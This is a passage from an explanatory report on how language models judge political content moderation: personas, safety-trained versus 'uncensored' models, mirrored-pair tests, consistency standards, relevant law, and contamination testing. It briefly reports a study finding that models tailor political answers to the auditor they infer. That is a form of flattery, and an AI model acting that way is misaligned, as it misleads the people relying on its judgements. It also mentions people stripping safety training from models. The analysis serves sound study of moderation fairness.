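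The table shows what an instruction can make a model do, not what it does by default, so it isn't evidence of the model's own politics. The researchers deliberately chose extreme personas, such as a Marxist, that platforms are unlikely to assign to their moderation models. Figures are comparable only within the same row and model, because only those describe the same posts. The attacks on communists, for example, may have been more obvious than those on Democrats. The set contained no harmless posts, so the table also can't show how many false alarms each persona caused.

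The result still matters to platforms because several people may write the prompt, and a slanted instruction could affect particular parties without visibly reducing accuracy. The risk is probably greatest for political targets. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested personas on hate speech against groups such as women, Muslims and Christians, and found that they had modest effects compared with the size of the model and the group under attack.

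### What safety training changes

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful language, and some people have removed or weakened this training to make "uncensored" versions. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared how well the two kinds of model judged hate speech when given political personas. The models with more safety training were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored ones 64.1%. The personas also swayed the uncensored models more easily, although supporters of these models expect less moralising to make their judgements more neutral.

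This counts against using an uncensored model as a shortcut to neutrality. It doesn't show that safety training itself makes models fairer, because the models also differed in other ways. Selvaganapathy and Nasim say they compared models as people deploy them. They also found that performance varied widely between target groups, that the models had trouble with irony, and that the models' confidence scores were too high to be useful.

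Resistance to personas can also be a disadvantage, because a model that ignores an instruction to favour the left may be equally hard to steer away from a slant it already has. A platform needs a model that follows the written policy and ignores irrelevant political cues, but a persona test can't distinguish such a model from one that resists instructions in general.

Asking a model to be neutral may not remove such a slant. Debevc and colleagues gave language models the Political Compass Test, and the larger models leaned left and libertarian when they had no persona. Telling Google's Gemma 3 27B to be a centrist reduced the share of economic questions it answered with "strongly" agree or disagree from 61% to 21%, but the share of its answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. The instruction mainly made the answers milder, which isn't possible when a moderation model must choose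 between keeping and removing a post.

A model's default lean is also hard to establish. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to guess which answer the person asking wanted to hear on 30 highly partisan survey questions. They named the answer Democrats prefer 75% of the time when they had no information about the person, 87% for a self-described progressive Democrat, and 19% for a conservative Republican. Some of the left-wing lean that researchers measure may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to the researcher, and a political questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing moderation verdicts directly.

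### When the speaker's identity should count

Moderators need to know who is speaking in other cases besides reclaimed slurs. An account can only impersonate a politician if someone else runs it, and a threat may be more serious if the same person has already threatened the same target.

In each case a rule gives the fact a specific role, but rules rarely give one to party membership. If the imaginary platform bans comparing voters to a disease, the ban applies however the author votes, so a verdict that changes with the author's party is a mistake.

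Ambiguous posts are harder to judge. "Send them all back", posted under an article about both asylum seekers and a shipment of faulty voting machines, could refer to either. If the author belongs to an anti-immigration party, a reader might reasonably conclude that it refers to the asylum seekers. Vallejo Vera and Driggers similarly say of their own results that cues can improve a judgement if the model's prior beliefs are correct. They add that nobody can easily check what those beliefs are or whether the next update will change them.

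Even a correct belief about a party can be unfair to a member. If 70% of the party's members who write this sentence mean asylum seekers, a model that relies on party membership will misread the other 30%. The writer's previous comment in the same thread would usually be better evidence, and using it holds people responsible for their own words. A platform could reasonably let the model consider conversation history and the specific facts named in its rules, but not party membership unless a rule mentions it.

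Many members of the US public seem to take a similar view. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, respondents were more willing to remove a post or suspend an account if the misinformation had severe consequences or the account had posted misinformation before. The account holder's party had little or no effect. Respondents were judging hypothetical cases, though, and people may be less even-handed when a real opponent has annoyed them.

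### Hiding the source

The simplest remedy is to remove the author's name, biography and party before a post is given to the model. This would have eliminated the effect of the labels in the Austrian experiment, since every version of a statement would have been identical. Hiding the source makes sense as the default for any rule that doesn't depend on the speaker.

Leaving a speaker's party out of the prompt doesn't remove clues to it from the text. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to look for signs of party in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Given one random tweet from each party, a simple measure of that activity would rank the Republican tweet as more Republican 94.5% of the time. Ordinary users are probably harder to identify than politicians. The result also doesn't prove that party information affects moderation verdicts, but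 the model could use it even when the prompt names no party. Malik and colleagues found that dialect changed more verdicts than a stated identity did, which suggests that such indirect clues can matter.

Names and other details in a post can also make its assigned author implausible. Yeste and colleagues replaced the names of the leaders and their parties with placeholders but kept other politicians' names, because many posts would have meant little without them. Even with the placeholders, a post that speaks on behalf of the government could only plausibly come from Sánchez. A keyword search found that at least 46% of the posts were implausible under one or more of the three leaders' names.

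Hiding the source can also remove information needed to apply a rule. A platform could have the model judge the text alone, then supply only the relevant facts if the model flags that the rule depends on them. For a slur that may be reclaimed, the platform might add the author's own statement of identity but leave out the party logo beside it. Reviewers could then see whether the added fact changed the verdict.

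### Checking both versions

A platform can also submit a post twice, swapping the political side the second time, and compare the verdicts. Suppose a model gives an insult a 64% chance of breaking the rules when it targets Northern voters and 44% when it targets Southern voters. With a threshold of 50%, the platform would remove only the version about Northern voters. If it uses the average of 54% for both, it removes both.

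This guarantees equal treatment for that pair but doesn't make the verdict right, since the policy might allow both posts. It also doubles the cost, although a platform could limit the check to political posts near the threshold. A safer use is to have a person review posts whose two verdicts differ, and to track which party the model's errors favour.

Swapping the parties in a post and comparing the verdicts works best for short insults and visible party labels. Many real posts refer to an event involving only one side. Swapping the parties in a post about a particular minister's resignation, for example, would make it false. Strictly requiring the same verdict for both versions could also erase differences that the policy intends. The results therefore depend on the quality of the pairs.

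### Training for consistency

Developers could instead train a model to treat the two sides alike. Phan and colleagues did this for chatbot answers using matched subjects such as socialism and capitalism. They measured "sentiment consistency", which is how similar the tone and framing are when the model answers the same question about each side, and "helpfulness consistency", which is how directly it answers. During training, a language model scored the answers and the chatbot learned from those scores. A different model scored the final test.

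| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |

After training on about 1,000 prompts, a small model outscored all the leading models in the test. Its score on a separate set of paired political requests also rose, from 82% to 98%. When the researchers instead gave Claude models a system prompt asking for even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

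The method needs both measures because a model can do well on one by behaving badly. A chatbot that hedges on every question is even-handed but useless, and so is a moderation model that keeps or removes everything. Using the method for moderation would therefore require rewarding correct verdicts on clear cases as well as equal verdicts on mirrored pairs.

The improvement may not carry over to moderation, which Phan and colleagues didn't test. The training also depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning answers used to define the midpoint for each subject. If its right-leaning answers were more extreme than its left-leaning ones, the trained model would learn a midpoint that was too far right. Phan and colleagues checked the quality of these answers but did not try ones written by people.

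### Beyond the United States and Austria

Most of this evidence comes from a few Western countries. In both Austria and Spain, the radical-right party name brought the largest penalty, which makes the result less likely to be peculiar to one party or one set of statements. But the Austrian models were classifying positions on immigration, while the Spanish personas were expressing support, so combining the results into a general estimate of bias against the right would be a mistake.

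American tests usually treat each party as having one opposite. In a multiparty system, an auditor has to decide whether the counterpart of the FPÖ is the Greens, which Vallejo Vera and Driggers place on the extreme left, or some smaller party. Many Green voters would object to the comparison. Testing every pair avoids the choice, but the number of pairs rises from one with two parties to 28 with eight.

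Language may be a smaller obstacle. When Debevc and colleagues gave models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, changing the language often moved the results by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10, but usually left the personas in the same order. This suggests that the models apply much the same political categories in every language. Those categories may fit badly in countries where the main divide is between the government and its opponents, or between regions, rather than between left and right.

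Where parties divide along religious or ethnic lines, an insult to a party's voters may also be an attack on a protected group, so the policy could require different verdicts on similar insults to two parties' voters. A model may also know little about a small or new party and judge it by its name. A platform entering a new country would need local people to choose which parties to compare and to say which differences in verdicts the policy allows.

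## Which standard of consistency a moderator should meet

Local advisers can tell a platform which differences between verdicts its policy allows. The platform still has to decide what kind of consistency to demand, whether its moderator is a model or a team of people. There are five plausible standards:

1. The moderator gives the same verdict when it sees the same post again.
2. It agrees with trained moderators at least as often as they agree with one another.
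3. It gives the same verdict on both posts in a mirrored pair.
4. It applies the same rule, for the same reason, to like cases.
5. Users who have read the published policy can predict its verdicts.

### What each standard lets through

Suppose that 3% of the imaginary platform's posts break its ban on comparing groups of people to animals, disease or filth, that few posts mention disease, and that any two trained moderators agree on 95% of posts. Four bad models would do as follows:

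| Model | Repetition | Agreement with moderators | Mirrored pairs | Same reason | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes every post | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Keeps every post | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Removes only posts containing "disease" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Follows the policy but keeps attacks on Southern voters | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

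The agreement test is easy to pass because most posts are harmless. A model that keeps every post passes with 97% agreement, although its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero. The slanted model is harder to catch. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 posts attack Southern voters. If the model disagrees with moderators on all 10 but agrees with them on 960 of the other 990, its overall agreement is 96%, one point higher than the moderators' agreement with one another. A good model can also fail the test if it enforces a rule that moderators habitually overlook, because it will agree with them less often.

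Meta's test for deployment is close to this standard. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that Meta compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. Experienced reviewers are a better benchmark than average ones, but Meta doesn't explain how it scores a post on which they disagree.

Testing with mirrored pairs, posts that match except for the party they discuss, identifies the slanted model but not the others, because a model can be equally wrong about both parties. For instance, the "disease" model removes the post about the Northern Party's border policy and would also remove any matching post about the Southern Party.

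Comparing a model's reasons can reveal unequal treatment that comparing its verdicts would miss. Suppose a model removes both posts about voters but cites the ban on comparisons for one and a rule against threats for the other. If threats carry a longer suspension, the two posters haven't been treated equally. But a model can repeat a bad reason, just as it can repeat a bad verdict. The "disease" model could cite the ban on comparing people to disease every time, even for the post about border policy. A tester can check a reason by changing the fact it relies on. If the model removes a post because it compares voters to disease, it should leave up "Northern Party voters are a mistake."

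All four models fail the predictability standard, but only because it requires that users be able to predict verdicts from the published policy. If learning from experience what to expect were enough, the model that removes everything would be the most predictable. An unfair policy can also meet the standard. If a platform announced that it protects Northern voters and nobody else, its users would predict its verdicts very well. On contested posts, users are likely to be as divided as moderators, so no verdict could match the expectations of a large majority until the platform published its interpretation of the rule.

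Any consistency standard also needs to require accuracy. On posts where informed people agree about how the policy applies, the platform should limit both the share of violations the model misses and the share of allowed posts it removes. If it limited only missed violations, a model could pass by removing everything. Contested posts have no agreed answer to check against, but the policy still rules out some verdicts. For example, a model could defensibly keep or remove "The Northern Party is a disease", but it couldn't justify removing the post as spam.

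When a policy has several defensible readings, the platform should choose one, publish it, and expect the model to apply it consistently when a post is resubmitted, reworded or changed to name a different party. Agreement with moderators is useful for finding problems but is a poor target.

### Noise and bias

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) divides errors of judgement into bias and noise. Bias is the average error, or how far the judges as a group lean one way. Noise is unwanted variation among judgements that should be the same. For numerical judgements, the mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, with noise measured as a standard deviation.

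Suppose reviewers rate posts for severity from 0 to 10, the platform removes anything rated 5 or more, and the correct rating for a particular insult is 6. Four moderators rate it 3, 5, 7 and 9. Their average is 6, so they have no bias, and their mean squared error of 5 comes entirely from noise. A model rates the insult 4 every time. It has no noise and a bias of −2, so its mean squared error is 4. The model does better by this measure, even though it would always wrongly leave the post up, while three of the four moderators would remove it.

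The book also distinguishes several kinds of noise. Some judges are stricter overall, some are stricter about particular kinds of case, and the same judge can vary from one occasion to the next. A platform that replaces 100 moderators with one model removes the differences between judges. But the model has its own level of strictness and its own blind spots, and because it decides every post, these become the whole platform's bias.

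Suppose any judge, human or model, has a 10% chance of misreading a rule that decides 1,000 posts. If 100 moderators review ten posts each, about ten moderators will misread the rule, and the platform will get about 100 verdicts wrong, rarely fewer than 40 or more than 160. If one model reviews all the posts, it has a 90% chance of getting none wrong and a 10% chance of getting all 1,000 wrong. The expected number of errors is 100 in both cases.

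Moderators' errors also partly cancel in the totals. If they wrongly remove about as many posts as they wrongly keep, the number of removals is roughly right, and each party's share may be too. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein warn against being reassured by such totals, because a wrong removal and a wrong approval are still two mistakes. Across the platform as a whole, though, scattered mistakes are less likely to disadvantage one party than a model's repeated error, which usually goes in one direction. The Oversight Board (2024) has warned that AI algorithms can "lean to one side of ideological divides".

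This comparison assumes that moderators err independently, but they often share training and guidance. The 40 or so moderators who misread Meta's policy when reviewing a cartoon that depicted Serbs as rats shared a bias.

Defenders of models reply that a repeated error is easier to find and correct. A thousand wrong removals with the same cause form a pattern, while scattered mistakes by ten moderators can look like ordinary carelessness. Meta says that its teams and technology review trends to catch problems early, and that it can quickly adjust a model.

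This reply is stronger the sooner someone notices the errors. If a model gets 1,000 posts a day wrong and engineers fix it after two days, it has made 2,000 errors. Moderators who make 100 errors a day would take 20 days to make as many. If nobody notices for 30 days, the model has made 30,000 errors and the moderators 3,000.

Noticing mistakes also requires an independent check. A model that reviews appeals of its own decisions or measures its own error rate will tend to confirm its mistakes. Posts that it wrongly leaves up may be especially hard to find, because their authors have no reason to complain.

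### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, sets no numerical standard of consistency. Its opening article sets out the goal of a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, 2022). The adopted text from the Council of the European Union contains the detailed duties.

Article 14 requires platforms to describe their moderation rules and tools, including any algorithmic decision-making and human review, in clear and unambiguous language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must enforce their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. A platform would probably fail the objectivity requirement if it removed only one party's insults, and the proportionality requirement if it removed everything.

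Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or demotes a post or suspends an account to tell the user which rule it relied on, why the post breaks that rule, what facts it considered, and whether it used automation. A model such as CoPE returns only 0 or 1, so the platform would need to produce the explanation some other way. The duty applies to each decision separately, so a platform could meet it while giving two users clear explanations that conflict with each other.

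Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". It can't decide them solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions, but the article doesn't specify how closely a person must examine each complaint. Most small companies are exempt. Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute to a certified independent body, though its decision doesn't bind either side.

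The rules have two gaps that matter for contested speech. Article 15 requires platforms to report, at least once a year, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, but it doesn't require separate figures for contested posts or for each political side. Article 14 requires platforms to tell users about significant changes to their terms, but on a plain reading, a platform could replace one model with another without telling users if its terms stayed the same, even if many verdicts changed.

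*Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that Article 14 could, in principle, bring fundamental rights into disputes between users and private platforms if its application follows European and international human rights standards. *Meta Regulation Terms of Service as Digital Order* argues that Article 14 moves platforms towards structured decisions that others can review. Both legal readings favour a moderator whose reasons outsiders can check over one whose decisions are merely stable.

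### The United States and Brazil

US law gives more weight to the platform's own freedom of speech. In the leading case, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* records that all nine justices voted to send the cases back because the lower courts hadn't properly analysed the challenges to the laws as a whole.

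The Court still explained that the First Amendment can protect a company that selects and arranges other people's speech when a government orders it to carry messages it would rather exclude. A state also may not interfere with private speech to promote its own idea of ideological balance. In a passage quoted by Reason, the Court found the Texas law unlikely to survive if the state used it to stop Facebook from applying its content standards to its main feed. A state that required platforms to pass a mirrored-pair test would probably meet the same objection. In the United States, then, platforms largely choose whether to promise equal treatment of political sides.

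The two state laws also required platforms to give users an individual explanation when they removed a post, much as Article 17 does. The Court noted at the start of its opinion, quoted in Rieders Travis' *Constitutional Law-First Amendment-Speech-Internet-Social Media*, that the parties had said far less about this requirement.

The protection is less certain when a language model interprets the policy. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads the decision as clearly protecting only a platform's enforcement of its own content guidelines. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but discussed AI in a separate opinion. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, she imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what that means. She asked whether a human being had then made an expressive choice,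 and left the question open.

The Civitas Institute quotes a similar doubt from another opinion in the case, about whether decisions that even an AI system's creators don't understand are as expressive as human ones. The lawyer Corbin Barthold, however, calls Barrett's opinion "wholly wrong" in *Barrett's Moody Concurrence* and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI.

Policy-as-prompt moderation with a detailed policy differs from Barrett's example because people at the platform have decided what to ban. The model's verdicts are less closely tied to that decision when it relies on its own prior instead of the policy. If courts take up Barrett's question, a platform may want evidence that its model's verdicts change when the policy does.

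Lower courts have since begun to use a related exception, according to the JOLT Digest. *Moody* left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards, and judges have cited that passage in cases against Meta and TikTok. The exception has little bearing on a model that enforces written rules.

In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, a duty that a US state probably couldn't impose. Wallace reports that the court backed the order with a threatened fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. It later gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it hadn't restricted either candidate. To prove that, Meta would have needed to compare how its systems treated each candidate's accounts and posts, because an average accuracy figure wouldn't show whether either had been restricted.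 By early November the court hadn't decided whether to fine the company, and federal prosecutors had filed a separate civil suit over account restrictions.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into how companies should use language models for moderation. It asked for public comments on six subjects:

- how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers
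- how to design the system, including which posts to send to people
- how to let a model analyse context without bias or invented output
- how models perform in languages with little training data, and on images, video and audio
- what to tell users, including about appeals
- how to test and audit the system

The list doesn't ask which kind of consistency to require, but nobody can compare models with reviewers or audit them without choosing one.

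The Board has early, confidential access to Meta's deployment of its language-model enforcement system. Outside researchers have no comparable access, but confidentiality may limit how much evidence the Board can publish. Its co-chairs asked for more openness when Meta announced its plans in March. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged the company to publish its test results, including those from deliberate attempts to make the models fail, and called for regular audits based on the models' actual performance.

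The Board plans a report with guidance for the whole industry but doesn't appear to have published it yet. Its other work in 2026 suggests it will give weight to predictability. In its first ruling on permanent account bans, in June, the Board called for greater consistency, clear information and fair appeals, according to MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

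In a submission to the Oversight Board, CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, argues that models need to recognise coded language, such as the juice box emoji that some users use to mean Jews. A model that compares only the words of two posts may miss that they mean the same thing. CyberWell also complains that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings, and wants the same rules to apply regardless of an account's reach. A tester could check this by submitting the same post with different follower counts, just as a mirrored pair swaps the party.

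### A single threshold or a range for people to decide

Contested posts are the hardest to moderate under every standard, and a platform can handle them in two main ways. It can set a single threshold and let the model decide every post, or set two thresholds and send the posts that fall between them to human reviewers.

Suppose the imaginary platform removes any post that its model rates more than 50% likely to break the rule. "The Northern Party is a disease" scored 52% under the original wording of the policy and 42% under a paraphrase, so the verdict depends on the wording. Now suppose the platform removes posts above 80%, keeps those below 20%, and has a person decide the rest. The ambiguous post goes to a person under either wording, and the clear posts get the same automatic verdicts as before. Some posts will still cross a threshold when the wording changes, but they will move between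 automatic treatment and human review rather than directly from "keep" to "remove".

Human review alone doesn't make the outcome consistent. If 70% of moderators would remove the ambiguous post, two users who publish it have a 42% chance of getting different verdicts. The chance is 34% with panels of three moderators and 27% with panels of five. Escalation avoids the model's bias but makes the verdict depend on which moderators review the post, whereas the single threshold would have treated both users alike.

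A platform can reduce both by escalating the policy question a post raises as well as the post itself. Policy staff could decide whether an attack on a party counts as an attack on its supporters and add the answer to the policy. People would then mainly need to review posts whose meaning depends on facts that no general rule can supply.

The platform also has to choose which posts to escalate. A model's confidence is an unreliable guide on disputed rules, so a platform could also escalate posts whose verdicts change when the wording is paraphrased or the party is swapped. It should test whether this selection is politically balanced. If attacks on Northern voters go to a review queue and attacks on Southern voters get an instant verdict, one side waits longer even when the final verdicts match.

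Delay can do as much damage as a wrong decision. Wallace reports that Meta promised Brazil's electoral court a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. A two-hour deadline might not have helped No Kings, which was suspended for 90 minutes at the height of its day of protest. For accounts like these, a person needs to review the restriction before it takes effect.

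Meta already gives selected accounts extra review through a programme called cross-check. In a statement on October 20, the Oversight Board (2026) questioned why No Kings wasn't in it. The Board also said Meta should have escalated the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts to expert reviewers, and asked for public measures of how well Meta's election enforcement works.

Extra review for prominent accounts is hard to reconcile with CyberWell's demand for equal enforcement. When Meta asked the Board for advice on cross-check, it described the problem as balancing fair and objective application of its rules against the need for flexibility and context. Extra review is compatible with equal enforcement if it changes who decides and when, but not the rule. Even then, accounts in the programme will probably suffer fewer wrongful removals than others. If more of one party's organisations qualify,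 that party gains an advantage that comparing final verdicts on reviewed posts would not reveal. The platform therefore also needs to publish the criteria for inclusion and check how they affect each side.

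## How to test consistency with material the model has not seen

A platform's test posts, their labels or the policy itself may already be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Researchers usually worry that contamination makes a model look more accurate than it is, but it can also make a model look more consistent. A model that has memorized the answer for a post will tend to give it on every run and under every wording. The tester then records a flip rate near zero and learns little about how the model would treat a new post.

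### How test material reaches a model

Test posts can enter the training data together with their labels. Many hate speech datasets are public, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of later training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the problem can also arise during fine-tuning and after release. For example, a platform that trains its model on past appeals could include posts it also uses as tests. Answers can also leak through the prompt if the system looks up precedents, so Mazzoni and Failla never used test labels as precedents.

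Famous moderation cases may also be in a model's training data. For example, the Oversight Board has published its ruling on the cartoon that depicted Serbs as rats. A model that removes the cartoon may be reproducing the ruling, so the cartoon is a poor test of whether the model can recognise an implicit comparison.

The policy itself is usually public, often in several versions. If a platform changes its rules after its model learned the old ones in training, the model may apply the old rules instead of the new ones in its prompt. The tester will notice this only on posts where the two versions give different results.

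Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested when models answer from memory. They wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people either the names of 995 public figures or matched invented names, and asked three recent models to label each person's occupation, age, country and gender from the text alone. When the text contradicted the public figure's real details, no model ever chose the remembered label. When the text left those details out, the right answer was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's real occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used that figure's name than when it used an invented one.

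If models treat policies the way they treated names in one study, my guess is that they will follow a clear clause that contradicts the rule they remember, and rely on memory where the policy doesn't cover a case. But the models in Mishra and colleagues' experiment often kept a category's familiar meaning even when the prompt contradicted it, though those models were older and mostly small.

### Detecting contamination

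When the training data is open, researchers can search it for test items. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that RedPajama, a public training corpus, contains 58.2% of the items in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning. Such searches usually look for long runs of matching words, so they can miss a paraphrased copy.

The developers of most leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it saw an item in training. One test gives the model the start of an item and checks whether it supplies the rest. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the example of a maths question containing the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age". A model that continues "Jerica is" with exactly the missing words has very likely memorised the question.

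This works less well for social media posts, because many are so short and formulaic that a model could complete them by guessing. A model might also have learned a post's label without being able to recite the post. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines false positives and false negatives in such tests. It cites a study by Liu and colleagues on models that complete texts word for word without explicit training on them.

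Another method uses the probability a model assigns to a text, which tends to be higher for text in its training data. But according to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), this signal can be weak in modern models, and small changes in wording can alter the result.

There is little direct evidence on whether models have already seen hate speech and moderation benchmarks. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which trained models on a combination of hate speech datasets, acknowledges that outsiders can hardly determine how contaminated closed models are. Establishing whether a model saw the texts together with their labels is even harder. Xiong's bachelor's thesis, *Which definition of hate speech* (2026), took a more practical approach and compared how Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 performed on existing material and on novel cases.

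These studies give reasons to suspect contamination but don't show how much it raises moderation scores. The effect could be small. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models don't always answer leaked questions correctly.

### Fresh, private and rewritten posts

The most direct way to test a model on unseen material is to use posts written after its training data ends. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (2025) used this approach in software engineering, comparing results on 300 code changes made after the release of DeepSeek-V3 with results on an older public test set. Accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower on the new material in all four comparisons. The researchers concluded that memorization had not inflated the old scores, but with a sample of 300 the margin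 of error is about 5 points either way, so slight inflation remains possible.

A lower score on new posts wouldn't prove contamination either, because the new posts may be harder. A model can do worse on this year's insults because they weren't in its training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models in two experiments on how hate speech changes over time and found that the results did not match those from fixed benchmarks.

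Fresh posts take less work to use in a consistency test than in an accuracy test, because testers can measure a flip rate without an answer key. Comparing two versions of a model requires posts newer than the training data of both, and the next version will require another set. Testers also have to turn off web search, or the model may find the posts online.

A private test set stays unseen longer than a public one, but outsiders can't check whether its posts are fair, and a platform that writes its own test has an interest in the result. An independent auditor could hold the posts instead. Testing a hosted model also sends the posts to its developer, so the tester needs a promise that the developer won't train on them. One compromise, used for WinoGrande and some other benchmarks, is to publish the test items and withhold the labels.

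Rewriting old posts changes wording the model may have memorised, although it may still recognise a famous case. Rewriting can also make the test harder or easier. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered standard test questions without changing the right answers. Typos and similar changes to words lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, depending on the model. Paraphrases written by a language model made little difference to most models and occasionally raised scores, perhaps because they standardised the language. A platform that has a model rewrite slang-filled political insults may therefore make the test easier than if it had used the original posts.

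### Reversing a clause of the policy

Even fresh posts can't reveal whether a model read the policy or remembered a similar one. To find out, the tester can change the policy and keep the posts. The imaginary platform's policy includes the sentence "Supporters of a political party count as a group." Suppose the tester reverses that sentence to "Supporters of a political party do not count as a group" and runs 100 posts under both policies. These invented results show how many verdicts change for three different models:

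| Model | Attacks on party supporters (40 posts, should change) | Attacks on other groups (40 posts, should not) | Criticism of policies (20 posts, should not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the supplied policy | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Applies a remembered rule | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Becomes more lenient in general | 24 | 21 | 0 |

The verdicts that should stay the same matter as much as those that should change. The last model changed 60% of the verdicts it was supposed to change, but it also stopped removing half of the attacks on other groups, so the 60% alone would overstate its steerability. ShieldGemma behaved somewhat like this when Chance and Chang added a rule on reclaimed slurs.

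The tester needs results under both policies. A model that had learned Meta's rule, which doesn't list party affiliation as a protected characteristic, would leave up all 40 attacks on party supporters under either policy. It would therefore get all 40 right under the reversed policy and all 40 wrong under the original.

Some verdicts may change only because the prompt is worded differently, so the tester should also run a paraphrase of the original policy and subtract the number of verdicts that change as a result.

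*RuleSafe-VL* breaks policies into separate rules and the relations between them, such as one rule overriding another or applying only if another is satisfied. A tester could also reverse an exception to check whether a model follows these relations. But some reversals are poor tests of memory. If the tester bans all criticism of policies, a model may refuse to enforce the ban because its developer's instructions take priority over the platform's. Neumann and colleagues describe this problem.

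Wang and Song's results suggest also testing cases the policy doesn't cover. The tester could delete the sentence about party supporters and run the shortened policy under Meta's name and then under an invented platform's name, changing nothing else. If the verdicts differ by more than repeated runs do, the model is probably filling the gap with what it memorized about Meta. In Wang and Song's study, hiding the person's name eliminated answers based on memorized information, so leaving the platform's name out of a moderation prompt would be a simple precaution.

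### Invented parties and real ones

Invented parties, such as a Northern Party and a Southern Party, are useful for checking whether a model can apply a rule evenly, because it has no posts about them to remember. But a model that treats the two alike may still treat Republicans and Democrats differently, since partisan bias comes from what a model has learned about real parties, and invented names remove those associations. Even an invented name may carry some associations. Italy, for example, had a real party called the Northern League.

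The tester can run the same posts with real party names and with invented ones. Suppose a model removes attacks on the invented Northern and Southern voters equally often, but removes attacks on one real party's voters 4 percentage points more often than identical attacks on the other's. The real names are then causing the gap. If the gap also appears with invented names, it has another cause, such as a mistake in how the tester wrote the pairs.

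For the real parties, the tester needs new posts about recent events, because well-known slogans and scandals will be common in the training data. New posts can't remove what the model has learned about the parties, which is what the test is meant to detect, but they can prevent it from repeating a verdict from its training data.

### How well ModerationBench avoids contamination

Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky posts from March to December 2025 for ModerationBench and released their own labels in September 2026. The models they tested can't have learned those labels in training, but may have been trained on some of the posts, which anyone can download.

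Bluesky's moderation labels are also public, so a model may have seen the labels for the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. But Bluesky publishes posts and labels in separate streams, which the researchers had to match up. A model is unlikely to have seen many posts next to their labels unless someone joined the streams before training.

The researchers also put Bluesky's public guidelines into the prompt almost unchanged, so a model could have applied them from memory. The detailed enforcement rules were largely new text. The models flagged fewer random posts when the prompt included these rules, which suggests they were using at least some of the text.

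The benchmark will be less trustworthy for models trained after its release. Majumdar and colleagues restrict access to non-commercial users, which should slow copying but can't prevent it. They suggest replacing the fixed set of posts with a continuing stream of new ones. They also leave open how changes to a policy affect a model's verdicts. Reversing a clause in the policy and retesting the model on the same posts would help to answer that.

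### A protocol with 18,000 calls

A platform could test several kinds of consistency together as follows:

1. Collect 300 posts newer than the training data of both model versions. Have people sort them until there are 100 clear violations, 100 clearly allowed posts and 100 contested ones.
2. Write a mirrored version of each post with the political sides swapped. Replace any post for which the swap makes a claim false or gives the policy a reason to treat the two versions differently.
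3. Write three wordings of the policy, and have policy staff confirm that they mean the same thing.
4. Submit every combination five times to each of the two versions, in random order, with each post in a separate conversation. Use the same settings as in live moderation.

That makes 300 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 18,000 calls. At the prices Majumdar and colleagues paid to run Bluesky's full policy, this would cost about $220 with Gemini 3.5 or $280 with GPT-5.6. Paying people to sort the posts and write the pairs would probably cost more.

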